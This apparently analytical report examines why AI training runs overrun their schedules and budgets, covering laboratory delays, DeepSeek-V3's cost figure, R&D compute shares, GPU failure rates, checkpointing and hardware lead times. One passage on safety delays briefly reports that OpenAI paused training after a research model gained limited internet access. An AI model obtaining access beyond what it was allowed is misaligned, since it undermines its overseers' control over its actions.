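| Training or software problems | Grok 4.8 | GPT-5 |
| Weak results | Grok 3.5 | Behemoth, Avocado |
| Changed plans | Grok 5 | Claude 3.5 Opus |
| Law or safety | No clear case | GPT-5.6, OpenAI's training pause |

Power was the bottleneck at Colossus 2. The local grid couldn't supply enough, so xAI bought a mothballed power station in Mississippi, according to Komersant. The company has also relied on gas turbines, and the civil rights organisation NAACP alleges in a lawsuit that it installed some of them without permits. ServerNews' *Spam и Gun Range* (2026) reports that Mississippi's environmental regulator sought about $6.1 million in penalties because xAI had started work on three sites before the necessary permit covered them. xAI seems to have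 saved time by taking legal risks that a competitor copying its schedule might not accept.

A data centre finished on time may still train models poorly. *SpaceX reportedly rented out Colossus 1 AI data center* (techyes.pages.dev) cites a Bloomberg report that xAI had planned to use three campuses as one cluster but had trouble with differences in hardware and slow communication. SpaceX later rented its entire first data centre to Anthropic.

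Musk blamed the delay to Grok 4.8 on new software. xAI had replaced two widely used tools and used C and C++ to rewrite its systems for reinforcement learning and for running models, which took "a little longer" than planned, according to Tesla Mag's *Grok 4.8 arrive cette semaine, annonce Elon Musk* (2026, in French). Cleaning the training data also took a lot of work. This is the clearest case of a team misjudging the engineering. xAI had trained several large models by then, so the team's inexperience was with its own new software.

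Behemoth could have finished training on schedule and still been too poor to release. The forecast that failed was about quality, which the formulas for compute and time don't cover. Counting delays caused by weak results as schedule overruns would make laboratories look worse at estimating training time than they are.

How much of Grok 5's delay comes from changed plans is unclear. After promising Grok 5, xAI added versions 4.5, 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, with parameter counts rising from 1.5 trillion for Grok 4.6 to 2.5 trillion for Grok 4.8. Qazinform's *Musk sets August target for Grok 4.6 launch* gave a figure of 2.1 trillion for Grok 4.7. xAI could have called any of these versions Grok 5 and reported a much shorter delay. OpenAI made a similar naming choice when it released Orion under a lower number.

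Legal and safety delays have so far mainly affected the established laboratories, perhaps because their models are more capable and attract more scrutiny. OpenAI needed clearance to release GPT-5.6 more widely, according to The Next Web's *SpaceXAI and Cursor could ship their first joint AI model*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. An 11-day pause would lengthen a 45-day run by about a quarter. OpenAI could not have predicted the pause from an engineering trial, and experience of earlier runs might not have helped either.

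### When and why companies announce dates

A company that announces dates earlier will miss more of them even if it forecasts equally well, because more can go wrong in the meantime. Google named a date for Gemini Ultra 64 days before the launch, and Altman announced GPT-4.5 only 15 days ahead, while Musk gave the first dates for Grok 3 and Grok 5 about five or six months in advance. This difference doesn't fully explain xAI's record, since it also missed dates for Grok 3.5 and Grok 4.8 that were only weeks away.

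The established laboratories may also have attempted harder runs. OpenAI was trying to train models larger than any before, while a newcomer can often follow published methods. If so, the established laboratories' record is more impressive than it looks. But this applies less well to xAI, whose clusters were among the largest in the world from the start.

New laboratories may also announce some early dates because they need to impress investors. LatestLY's *Grok 5 Release in 2026* (2026) reports that in January 2026, days after its first deadline for Grok 5 had passed, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion and that the model was in training. In India, 12 teams in the government programme have been competing for scarce private capital. Financial Express' *AI mission startups face funding gap* found that Sarvam had raised nearly $300 million, while some of the others had raised only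 a few million. None of this proves that any particular date was dishonest.

Competition may also influence the dates laboratories announce. Musk promised Grok 5 on the day OpenAI released GPT-5, when some customers could still be persuaded to wait several months for it.

Contracts can make it more expensive to miss a construction date. Anthropic's payments to SpaceX will rise to about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the promised capacity, which Teslarati says is due in December 2026. On 31 October, Musk said that two new buildings, meant to hold about 420,000 chips together, would start operating soon, Gun Range in late November and Spam in December, according to Tesla Mag's *Un stand de tir et un entrepôt de Spam*. Musk gave these dates only weeks in advance, for a kind of project that xAI has completed several times, so they are a fairer test of its forecasting than the first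 date for Grok 5.

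## How much compute does a forecast of the final run leave out?

An organisation can forecast its final training run accurately and still run out of money, because that run is only part of the work. It also has to pay for experiments, failed attempts and synthetic data (training material that other models generate) before the run, and for further training after it. An established laboratory can look up the total in its accounts, but a newcomer mostly sees what other developers publish, which is often the cost of one successful run. If the newcomer bases its budget on that figure, it will leave out the other costs, even if it allows carefully for low utilisation and crashes.

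### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The most famous number of this kind belongs to DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) breaks it down:

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer passages | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
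| Later training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek used a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips and priced the GPU-hours at an assumed rental rate, so the dollar total doesn't show what it paid. The GPU-hour count looks sound, since *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimated about 2.5 million GPU-hours from the model's size and data, roughly 10% below DeepSeek's own total. The paper's cost estimate was only $2.9 million because it assumed cheaper compute.

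DeepSeek's researchers said that the $5.6 million covers only the official training of V3 and excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (An ablation experiment removes or changes one part of a design to see how much it matters.) The figure also excludes the cost of developing two other models that V3 drew on. DeepSeek had already tested the main parts of the design in DeepSeek-V2, and during later training it transferred reasoning ability to V3 from a model in its R1 series, which probably helps explain why later training took only 5,000 GPU-hours. A newcomer would also need some luck to match the figure, since DeepSeek never had to return to an earlier checkpoint during the main training.

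It is easy to omit the exclusions when quoting the number. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic disciplines, compares the $5.6 million with estimates of $50–100 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and doesn't mention the exclusions. The comparison may be fair if both numbers cover only a final run, but a reader could easily mistake $5.6 million for the cost of developing such a model from scratch.

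V3's tiny allowance for later training would be a particularly bad guide today. Reflection's Beam used 3.2 million GPU-hours for its main run and roughly 7 million for reinforcement learning, the latter estimated from the number of chips and weeks. A planner who applied V3's proportions to Beam would have set aside about 150,000 GPU-hours for everything after the main run, including only about 6,000 for later training such as reinforcement learning.

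### Three companies' research spending

Companies rarely disclose how much compute they use outside their final runs. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), disclosed their total spending on research compute when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) used the listing filings to estimate how much of each total went to final runs. Epoch AI, which published the article in its newsletter, had earlier made a similar estimate for OpenAI.

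The totals cover compute for research and development (R&D). MiniMax, for example, books training, fine-tuning and experiments together as R&D, and counts the cost of running models for customers separately. Denain and Wu had to estimate the final runs themselves, in four steps:

1. They listed the models each company had released over a year. That year began one quarter after the spending period, because a company pays for training some months before a release.
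2. They took each model's training compute in FLOP from Epoch AI's database, and used a range where the developer had disclosed too little.
3. They converted FLOP into GPU-hours, assuming utilisation of 15% to 35% for the main training and less for reinforcement learning, and then into dollars at $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour.
4. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values from these ranges.

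Denain and Wu count later training as part of the final run, so the main run alone would account for an even smaller share of compute than they report.

Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI come from press reports about documents OpenAI had shown investors. These put 2024 spending at $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which gives a full research cost of $2 billion and a total of $5 billion. The released models included GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and the video model Sora Turbo.

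| Company | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |

The two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, are more useful comparisons for a newcomer than OpenAI. MiniMax began developing models only in 2022, and each company spent less than a twentieth of what OpenAI did. If the sample had included only OpenAI, the low share might have been peculiar to a very rich company trying to stay ahead of its competitors. But MiniMax and Z.ai had both trained several large models by 2025, so the sample doesn't include any organisation's first project.

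### How uncertain are the shares?

The estimate of OpenAI's share depends mostly on the cost of GPT-4.5's training run. Epoch AI's 10th to 90th percentile ranges for that run were 40,000 to 100,000 chips in the cluster, 90 to 165 days of training and $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. If these three inputs are independent, there is an 80% chance that the run cost between about $200 million and $750 million. Adding the other models at their middle estimates gives OpenAI a share of roughly 6% to 17%. The $5 billion total is also uncertain. If OpenAI was spreading its research costs over three years, the total would be $6 billion and the central estimate of the share would be 8%. If the $1 billion was the whole research bill, the central estimate would be 12%.

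MiniMax's share depends on Hailuo 02, a video model whose training compute the company hasn't disclosed. Denain and Wu estimate its training cost at $5 million to $51 million, with a median of $18 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% range of 6.4% to 23.5%. They note that this figure is too low because the R&D total still includes whatever MiniMax spent on developing Hailuo.

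MiniMax's total also has a discrepancy. The company's filing gives its training costs as percentages of revenue, which work out at $141 million for calendar year 2024 and about $180 million for October 2024 to September 2025, the period Denain and Wu say they used. If they divided by $141 million, the correct share is closer to 18%. But they probably used the larger total and misreported it. Excluding Hailuo lowers the share by 10.4 percentage points, which is about $19 million out of $180 million but only $15 million out of $141 million, and their median for Hailuo 02 is close to $19 million. With the larger total, raising the Hailuo 02 estimate alone from the bottom of its range to the top increases MiniMax's share from about 15% to 41%.

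Denain and Wu's article gives no range for Z.ai. It uses the same assumptions about utilisation and price as for MiniMax, so the range is probably about as wide as MiniMax's without Hailuo, or roughly 6% to 24%. The $216 million total may be too low because it covers only fees to outside providers, not Z.ai's own hardware. In a separate breakdown, Epoch AI puts the company's R&D compute at $183 million for the first half of 2025 alone. That would leave just $33 million for the previous six months, which seems too little. If Z.ai spent half as much in those months as in the first half of 2025, its share would be just under 10%.

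Another omission has the opposite effect. The conversion from FLOP to dollars has no separate term for effective training time, so it may leave out some of the hours that final runs lost to crashes. If only 80% of the time was effective and the utilisation range doesn't already allow for this, Z.ai's share would be about 15%.

These are big uncertainties, but in none of the ranges do final runs reach half of R&D spending.

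The final runs' shares would be higher if they measured FLOP instead of money. Experiments usually get less arithmetic out of each GPU-hour, because chips sit idle between them and researchers spend time on failed jobs and debugging. If experiments had half the utilisation of the final runs, final runs that took 10% of the spending would account for about 18% of the FLOP. The share of spending is the more relevant figure for a budget.

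All three shares are from 2024 and 2025 and may have changed since. Z.ai's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports R&D expenses 34% higher than a year earlier, but doesn't separate spending on final runs from the rest.

### From a share to a budget

If the final run uses a share *f* of all the research compute an organisation needs, a budget that covers only that run is too small by a factor of 1/*f*. With a share of 10%, the organisation needs ten times what it planned. If DeepSeek's $5.576 million final run had the same share as OpenAI's, DeepSeek's total would be $58 million. Z.ai's share would give $45 million, and MiniMax's $25 million. DeepSeek may have spent much more or much less, since these shares come from other companies.

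For a single project, 1/*f* is too pessimistic, because a company's R&D spending covers several models, including some that it will release later or never. Denain and Wu add up the final runs of all the released models, so they don't attribute all the spending to one model. But the total still includes research that none of those models needed.

A hypothetical company spends $100 million on R&D compute in a year and releases two models, whose final runs cost $12 million together. Experiments and failed attempts for those two models cost another $30 million. The remaining $58 million goes to next year's model, an abandoned video generator and basic research. The final runs are 12% of the total, so 1/*f* is 8.3. But developing the two models cost only $42 million, or 3.5 times the cost of their final runs.

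If a project needs a fraction *g* of the spending outside final runs, relative to the size of its own run, the formula becomes:

actual compute cost ÷ budget for the final run = 1 + *g* × (1/*f* − 1)

For the invented company, *g* is $30 million out of $88 million, or about a third. The next table applies the formula to the three real companies.

| Share taken from | Project needs a quarter of the other spending | Project needs half | Project needs all |
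|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (9.6%) | 3.4 | 5.7 | 10.4 |
| Z.ai (12.3%) | 2.8 | 4.6 | 8.1 |
| MiniMax (22.6%) | 1.9 | 2.7 | 4.4 |

Nobody has measured *g* for a new laboratory. It could be higher than for an established one, because a company with five models can use the same experiment for all of them, while a newcomer with one model has to count all of the experiment's compute towards that model. Even if *g* were a quarter, the error would be at least as large as the time OPT-175B lost to failures and restarts.

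Developers also have to pay staff. According to Epoch AI's breakdown, MiniMax spent 34 cents on staff for every dollar of R&D compute in the first nine months of 2025, and Z.ai spent 39 cents in the first half of the year. These figures cover all staff, not just researchers. A company that plans to sell its model also needs chips to run it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split about evenly between R&D and serving users.

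Few newcomers publish a budget for anything beyond the final run, so the number that make this mistake is unknown. Those that do may make it because they don't know what other laboratories spent on experiments.

### What can a newcomer skip?

Companies behind the leaders can avoid some of the search for a good design by reading the leaders' papers, hiring their staff or training on their models' output. Sometimes it helps just to know that a method works. Denain and Wu reasoned that these companies should therefore spend a larger share of their R&D compute on final runs. MiniMax's share fits this, but mainly because of the uncertain estimate for Hailuo 02, and Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive.

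Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives better examples of imitation with limited resources. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several laboratories built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, some with several times less compute. Training on another model's answers can also take very little compute. About 4 billion tokens, less than 0.03% of the text DeepSeek used for V3's main training, are enough to transfer much of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning ability to another model.

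According to the same article, copying probably doesn't remove most of the cost of experiments, because MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final runs. This is good evidence about companies trying to catch up with the leaders, but weaker evidence about a newcomer that only wants to reproduce a year-old published model. MiniMax and Z.ai have more to test because they are developing new designs and several kinds of model.

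A published recipe mostly saves a newcomer from choosing among designs. The newcomer still has to check that its own code, data and cluster work, and BigScience found the two months of preparation before BLOOM's run harder than the run itself. If copying reduced the need for other compute to a tenth of what the three companies' spending implies, a budget for the final run alone would be too small by a factor of 1.3 based on MiniMax's share, 1.7 based on Z.ai's and 1.9 based on OpenAI's.

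## Can a new laboratory know its failure rate in advance?

A new laboratory can estimate its failure rate from another laboratory's published record, but its actual rate could easily be two or three times higher or lower. Published rates differ about fivefold even after adjusting for cluster size. The time lost to each failure varies much more, from about five minutes to several hours. That time depends largely on recovery software, so a laboratory has more control over it than over the failure rate.

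### Why can one failed chip stop a whole run?

In a large training run, engineers split the model and its data among all the chips, which exchange results at every step. If one chip fails, the others can't finish the step. The whole job then usually stops and restarts from the latest checkpoint.

When a machine fails, a training run loses only the work done since the last checkpoint, on average half the interval between checkpoints. The run also stops while staff or software detect the failure, replace the faulty machine and reload the model.

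If chips fail independently and equally often, the average time between failures in a cluster is the average for one chip divided by the number of chips. *MCCL* (2026), which describes software for passing data between chips, gives an example with network links. Even if each link lasts five years on average, a cluster of 100,000 chips is likely to have its first failure within half an hour. Five years is about 43,800 hours, and dividing that by 100,000 gives about 26 minutes.

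The effective training time then depends on two averages:

effective training time = M ÷ (M + R)

Here M is the running time between failures and R is the time lost to each one, including the erased work. If M is three hours, effective training time is about 92% of the total when R is 15 minutes and 67% when R is 90 minutes. A run that needs 45 days without interruptions would take about 49 days with the shorter recovery and about 68 with the longer one.

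Adding chips doesn't reduce the days lost to failures. Suppose a run needs 90 days of training, fails every six hours and loses 90 minutes each time. It will have 360 failures and lose 22.5 days. With twice as many chips, the same training needs only 45 days, but failures come every three hours, so the run still has 360 failures and loses 22.5 days. The whole schedule therefore falls from 112.5 days to 67.5, a reduction of 40% rather than half.

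### Borrowing Llama 3's failure rate

Many papers cite the interruption record of Meta's Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 H100 chips, or one every 3.1 hours. The rate depends on which interruptions are counted. Including the 47 planned ones shortens the average gap to 2.8 hours, and counting only the 78% of unexpected interruptions that Meta attributed to hardware lengthens it to 4.0 hours. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives 2.78 hours as the time between hardware failures for this run, but that figure matches the count of all interruptions, including planned ones.

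A job on 1,024 chips uses a sixteenth as many, so by the simple model it should fail about every 50 hours. But Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, give a figure of 7.9 hours for jobs of this size on Meta's research clusters, which would mean about six times as many failures. Other researchers have repeated the number, including in *TrainMover* (2024), which lists it alongside Llama 3's.

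The 7.9-hour figure conflicts with the rest of the paper, so it is probably a mistake, or else it counts something other than hardware failures. Kokolis and colleagues measured 6.50 failures per 1,000 servers a day on the larger research cluster and 2.34 on the smaller. Each server holds eight chips, so a 1,024-chip job would fail every 29 hours at the first rate and every 80 hours at the second. Llama 3's 50 hours falls between the two. The paper also reports a failure about every ten hours for jobs with around 4,000 chips. That is less often than every 7.9 hours, although jobs of that size should fail four times as often as 1,024-chip jobs.

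Rules of thumb can be just as misleading. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) tells readers to expect a failure every four to eight hours on 512 chips. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports that a run on 480 B200 chips, Nvidia's generation after the H100, failed every 56 hours. In that run, the Korean company Upstage was training Solar Open, a 102-billion-parameter model, with Lablup's cluster management software.

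The next table converts several records to the same units, assuming eight chips per server. The rows for ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, exclude deliberate restarts and assume the two runs lasted 90 and 30 days.

| Record | Chips | Failures per 1,000 servers a day | Implied time between failures on 1,024 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, dense model | 9,600 | 1.4 | 130 hours |
| Meta, 2026 | about 32,000 | 2.3 | 80 hours |
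| Meta's smaller research cluster | various | 2.3 | 80 hours |
| ByteDance, mixture-of-experts model | 9,600 | 2.6 | 72 hours |
| Llama 3 | 16,384 | 3.8 | 50 hours |
| Meta's larger research cluster | various | 6.5 | 29 hours |
| Solar Open | 480 | 7.1 | 26 hours |

The 2026 rate for Meta comes from *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026). Foreman's rule of one failure per server per year equals 2.7 in the table's units, so it is a reasonable middle value.

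Luck doesn't explain the whole spread. Llama 3's rate predicts about 12 failures in Solar Open's 1,294 hours of training, and there were 23.

### Why do the rates differ?

The reported failure rates differ partly because the organisations counted failures differently. Kokolis and colleagues counted a failure when a server went down, or when a health check found a fault around the time a job crashed. This excludes most bugs in users' own code. Lablup counted every abnormal end to a run. ByteDance's numbers may be too low because they cover four ways of resolving an incident and don't list simple restarts separately.

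Deliberate restarts can make an even larger difference. Wan and colleagues describe a job on 1,000 chips that started 28 times in ten days, or once every 8.6 hours, because engineers repeatedly stopped it to change the code as well as to fix faults. If the puzzling 7.9-hour figure includes restarts like these, it is weak evidence of how often hardware fails.

Workload also affects the failure rate. Meta built its two research clusters to the same design, but the larger one, which trained some of Meta's language models, had nearly three times the failure rate and needed replacement chips about three times as often. Kokolis and colleagues suggest that the larger cluster's jobs may have put more strain on the chips. At ByteDance, a mixture-of-experts run failed almost twice as often as a dense one on the same size of cluster. The mixture-of-experts run relied on more custom code, and engineers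 had to return to an earlier version 14 times in one month, compared with 12 times in three months for the dense run.

Chip generation is a less convincing explanation. *Leto* (2026) cites a study in which H100s had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per chip as A100s, perhaps because they have more memory. Yet Llama 3's H100s failed less often than the A100s in Meta's larger research cluster. Solar Open's high rate may partly reflect early faults in a new kind of chip, like those described in the *Salamandra Technical Report*. But Liu and colleagues, who also used 480 chips, had hardware trouble "almost every week", while Solar Open had about three failures a week.

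A laboratory can't rely on a cluster's failure rate to stay the same. On Meta's larger research cluster, the monthly average ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 failures per 1,000 servers a day within a year. A 1,024-chip job would have failed every 75 hours at the lowest rate and every 11 hours at the highest. A driver bug was the main cause of failures in late 2023, and a handful of servers with bad network links pushed the rate up in summer 2024. Some increases appeared only because operators had added a health check that detected faults they had previously missed.

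Those bad links also show that failures aren't independent. Kokolis and colleagues call servers that fail repeatedly "lemon nodes". On the larger cluster, lemon nodes made up 1.2% of the servers but affected 13% of daily jobs, and removing them cut the failure rate of jobs with at least 512 chips from 14% to 4%. Of the ten Solar Open failures that Lablup could trace from error codes, three happened on one server and two on another.

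Finding servers that fail repeatedly, or "lemons", takes time, because any machine can fail once. Meta's researchers set their detection thresholds using 28 days of records from a cluster already in use. A new cluster has no such records, so a newcomer may discover most of its lemons during the training run. If the laboratory finds these machines and has spares to replace them, the early failure rate could overstate the rate in later weeks.

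### How much does each failure cost?

Large laboratories now lose very little training time to each ordinary failure. Salpekar and colleagues report 95% to 97% effective training time on about 32,000 chips, with 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, which implies a loss of five to eight minutes per interruption. Llama 3's effective training time was above 90%, so it lost at most about 17 minutes per interruption on average, and engineers had to intervene significantly only three times in 54 days.

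ByteDance's recovery system, ByteRobust, achieved up to 97% productive training time over three months on 9,600 chips. It keeps tested spare machines ready and can save a checkpoint at every step, which slows training by less than 1%. When it can't identify the faulty machine, it removes the whole group of suspected machines instead of leaving thousands of chips idle during the search. After it located the fault behind the most common type of GPU error, training restarted in 93 seconds on average.

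Solar Open lost far more time per failure. Each failure erased an average of 0.98 hours of work. The median stop then lasted 3.3 hours when people restarted the job and 1.9 hours when software did, but this comparison is rough because software succeeded only four times. Manual restarts took up to 53 hours, partly because some failures happened at night or at weekends.

A typical failure with a manual restart therefore interrupted training for a little over four hours. With 56 hours between failures, about 93% of the time is still effective training time. On a cluster the size of Llama 3's, with a failure every three hours or so, the same recovery time would reduce that share to about 42%. A laboratory could complete a run on a few hundred chips without finding out that its recovery is much too slow for a much larger one.

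Planners can choose the checkpoint interval with a standard formula, which balances the time spent saving against the work a failure erases:

best interval = √(2 × time to save × M)

Solar Open took about 18 seconds to save a checkpoint during its main stage, which gives a best interval of 45 minutes between saves. The team saved every 2 hours 13 minutes. This made little difference, because saving and lost work together took up 2.2% of the time instead of 1.3%. If failures came every three hours, the best interval would be about ten minutes, and a team that still saved every 2 hours 13 minutes would lose more than an hour of work at each failure.

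The formula works well even with a rough estimate of the failure rate. If failures come four times as often as a planner expects, the planner will choose a checkpoint interval twice as long as the best one, but this raises the total time lost to saving checkpoints and redoing erased work by only about 25%. Uncertainty about the rate therefore doesn't justify losing hours of work to each failure.

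Other causes of slow recovery are harder to foresee. Loading Solar Open's data at the start of a job took more than eight hours on 60 servers, although tests on two to four servers had shown no major problem. Five organisations had to compare their records to find the cause, and the fix cut the time to under eight minutes. Another time, automatic restarts kept failing for hours because nobody had renewed the software licences after replacing some hardware.

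Recovery can also slow as the cluster grows. On Meta's systems, reconnecting the chips took 17 seconds with 16,000 chips and about 200 seconds with 98,000. At 100,000 chips, Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes and a ten-minute recovery each time. That leaves eight minutes of training in every 18, or 44% of the time.

If Meta had scaled up its own rate from 32,000 chips, it would have predicted a failure every 50 minutes and an effective training time of 80%. Meta's estimate of 18 minutes closely matches the rate on its larger research cluster, so it may have used that older rate, although the paper attributes the estimate to production data. Meta has some of the best failure records in the world, yet its own two rates differ almost threefold.

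Meta's solution restarts only the group of chips containing the fault while the rest of the cluster keeps training. This cut the stall to three minutes and raised effective training time from 44% to 80%.

A newcomer can't simply look up which recovery method will suit it. *FailBench* (2026) tests eight methods and found no earlier study that compared them across different ways of dividing up the training on the same cluster. *Leto* cites very different figures for the share of failures that need only a restart on the same hardware: 22.7% across 19 large jobs at ByteDance and 73% in a study with 256 chips.

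ByteRobust's 97% may not carry over to reinforcement learning, either. *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (2025) found that restarts under ByteRobust added about 20% to the training time, while a system designed for reinforcement learning kept restart time below 5% of the total. The researchers triggered a fault every ten steps, far more often than faults occur on a real cluster, so the 20% is close to a worst case.

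### What do hardware failure rates miss?

Some faults slow a run without stopping it, and one slow machine can hold back thousands. Lablup cites a study of clusters with more than 10,000 chips, in which 59% of jobs using 512 to 1,024 chips had this problem and finished about 35% late on average. If the other jobs had no delay, the average delay across all jobs of that size would be about 20%. Another study it cites found that slow machines wasted 10.4% of GPU-hours, mostly because software had divided the work unevenly, so replacing hardware wouldn't have helped much.

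These delays lower utilisation but don't affect M or R, because the run never stops. A planner who measured utilisation on a few healthy machines would miss them. *MCCL* cites an average duration of 72 minutes for slowdowns caused by network congestion and notes that those caused by faulty hardware can last much longer. Solar Open's operators had no record of each step's speed, so they noticed slow servers only by comparing sessions.

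A job can also stop without reporting an error. One of Foreman's runs, unattended on a Friday night, logged its 37th step and then nothing more. After 30 minutes, monitoring software shut it down, replaced one server that may have been at fault, and restarted training within seconds. Without such software, a stalled job can use up its whole time slot.

Silent data corruption is worse, because the chip keeps running but produces wrong results. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026) deliberately introduced such errors while training models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. Some caused a brief spike in the model's prediction error, and others changed the parameters permanently. Repeating the last step repaired most of the harm when a detector flagged the error immediately. If nobody notices for days, the recent checkpoints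 may be damaged too, and the team has to restart from a much older one.

Detectors miss many cases of silent data corruption. *TrainSDC* (2026) describes a detector that caught 71% of the errors introduced into one small model and 63% in another, with one false alarm in 1,628 normal steps. It caught only about two-fifths of the smallest errors. Wan and colleagues report that Nvidia's diagnostic tool finds about 70% of cases. Kokolis and colleagues say that users of Meta's research clusters rarely complained about silent corruption, but this is weak evidence that it was rare, since users can't complain about errors they don't notice.

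On Meta's 32,000-chip cluster, numerical errors and silent corruption caused 37 interruptions, about 5% of the total. Engineers traced all 37 to seven servers, but each investigation took between several hours and several days. At ByteDance, recovering from an invalid numerical result took 71 minutes on average, about 46 times as long as recovering from a common GPU error.

A few such cases can account for more lost time than all the routine ones. Suppose that 95 of every 100 failures stop the run for six minutes each and the other five stop it for 12 hours each. The average loss is then 42 minutes, and the five long stops account for 86% of the lost time. A newcomer that accurately timed a few ordinary restarts would estimate R at six minutes, which is much too low.

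Whether a run diverges, meaning that training breaks down numerically, depends more on the model and its settings than on the number of chips. Meta never had to intervene for this reason during Llama 3's main training. Foreman's failed attempts to train an 80-billion-parameter model used three different methods of updating the parameters, and one attempt took about 6,100 server-hours. Restarting from a checkpoint would have repeated the failure, because the settings were at fault.

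### How does an unknown rate change the forecast?

Not knowing the failure rate makes the forecast less certain and raises its average. Suppose again that a run would take 45 days without interruptions. The laboratory thinks failures could come every one, three or five hours, with each rate equally likely.

| Time between failures | Total time if each failure costs one hour | Total time if each failure costs six minutes |
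|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90 days | 49.5 days |
| 3 hours | 60 days | 46.5 days |
| 5 hours | 54 days | 45.9 days |
| Average of the three | 68 days | 47.3 days |

If each recovery takes an hour, a planner who uses the middle value for the failure rate will forecast 60 days, but the average outcome is 68, because frequent failures can add 30 days while infrequent ones can save only six. A planner with an unbiased guess about the failure rate can therefore still forecast too little time on average. If each recovery takes six minutes, the same uncertainty adds less than a day to the average, and the gap between the best and worst cases shrinks from 36 days to under four.

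Routine training failures differ from most disruptions in construction or software projects, such as a strike or a late delivery, because a training run can restart from a recent checkpoint. They are also so frequent that their total number varies little by chance. A 45-day run that fails every three hours on average has about 360 failures, and chance would typically change that number by only about 5%.

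The older evidence applies better to the rare, long stops. A corrupted server or an unstable model can delay training by days, may happen twice or never, and may need someone who has seen the problem before. An established laboratory has an advantage even if it can't estimate the failure rate any better, because its engineers have already automated the common repairs and have more time for the unfamiliar ones.

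## How do changing hardware and methods affect the forecast?

Records of past training runs go out of date quickly. A road builder can still learn from a road finished ten years ago, but an AI developer planning a run in late 2026 may use chips that weren't on sale two years earlier and software that engineers are still fixing. The outside view bases a forecast on a reference class, a set of similar past projects, and past training runs become less similar to new ones every year.

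Software updates alone can make training much faster. In *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, Patel and Nishball (2025) compare tests in which 128 H100s trained a 175-billion-parameter model the size of GPT-3. Utilisation rose from 34% with the January 2024 version of Nvidia's software to 54% with the December version. A planner who still used the January figure in December would have forecast a run nearly 60% too long.

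Failure records also go out of date. Faults in the chips' computing units used to be the top cause of interruptions on Meta's 32,000-chip cluster. Salpekar and colleagues report that they had fallen to fourth, causing 7.4% of interruptions, after engineers tackled specific faults and isolated bad chips more aggressively.

In both cases, the old record was too pessimistic. But old records can also be too optimistic, for instance about how long it takes to get electrical equipment or how smoothly a new chip will run. Ageing records therefore make forecasts less accurate, but not always in the same direction.

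### Late chips, power and buildings

A late hardware delivery doesn't change the number of GPU-hours a run needs, but it postpones the start, and the organisation has to pay its engineers while they wait.

Such delays are common. Of 110 data centre projects due to open in 2025, 26% were late and another 10% quietly changed their target dates, according to Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026). These figures come from Sightline Climate, so SemiAnalysis' objection that Sightline's sample contains many speculative projects may apply here too. But large, well-funded projects also slip. MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises* reports that in December 2025, Oracle delayed several data centres for OpenAI from 2027 to 2028.

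Old delivery times for power equipment can mislead planners. Before 2020, a large transformer took 24 to 30 months to arrive. It can now take up to five years, according to Zhou in *US AI expansion hit by power shortages*, while AI companies want their data centres running in under 18 months. A planner who relied on the old figures could be wrong by two and a half years or more.

SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026), based on satellite monitoring of 138 projects, finds that data centres now take five months less to build. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* cites the same company's data as evidence that major projects will miss their 2026 deadlines by more than three months, which the companies deny. Both findings can be true, because the first excludes projects still waiting for power or permits to break ground, and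 because a project can be built faster than before and still miss a deadline that assumed an even faster build.

New chips can also be late. Network World reported in April 2026 that the research firm TrendForce had cut its forecast for the share of Nvidia's 2026 shipments that would be Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, from 29% to 22%. If total shipments stayed the same, that would mean about a quarter fewer Rubin chips. Nvidia has since announced that Rubin is ramping into full production. Tom's Hardware reports that the rack Nvidia designed for the next version, Rubin Ultra, has been delayed to 2028 (*Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra slips to 2028*).

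How much of this affects a newcomer depends on the size of its project. In an essay on lead times, the time between planning a model and deploying it, Epoch AI estimates how long each kind of constraint takes to overcome:

| Main constraint | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | About zero |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
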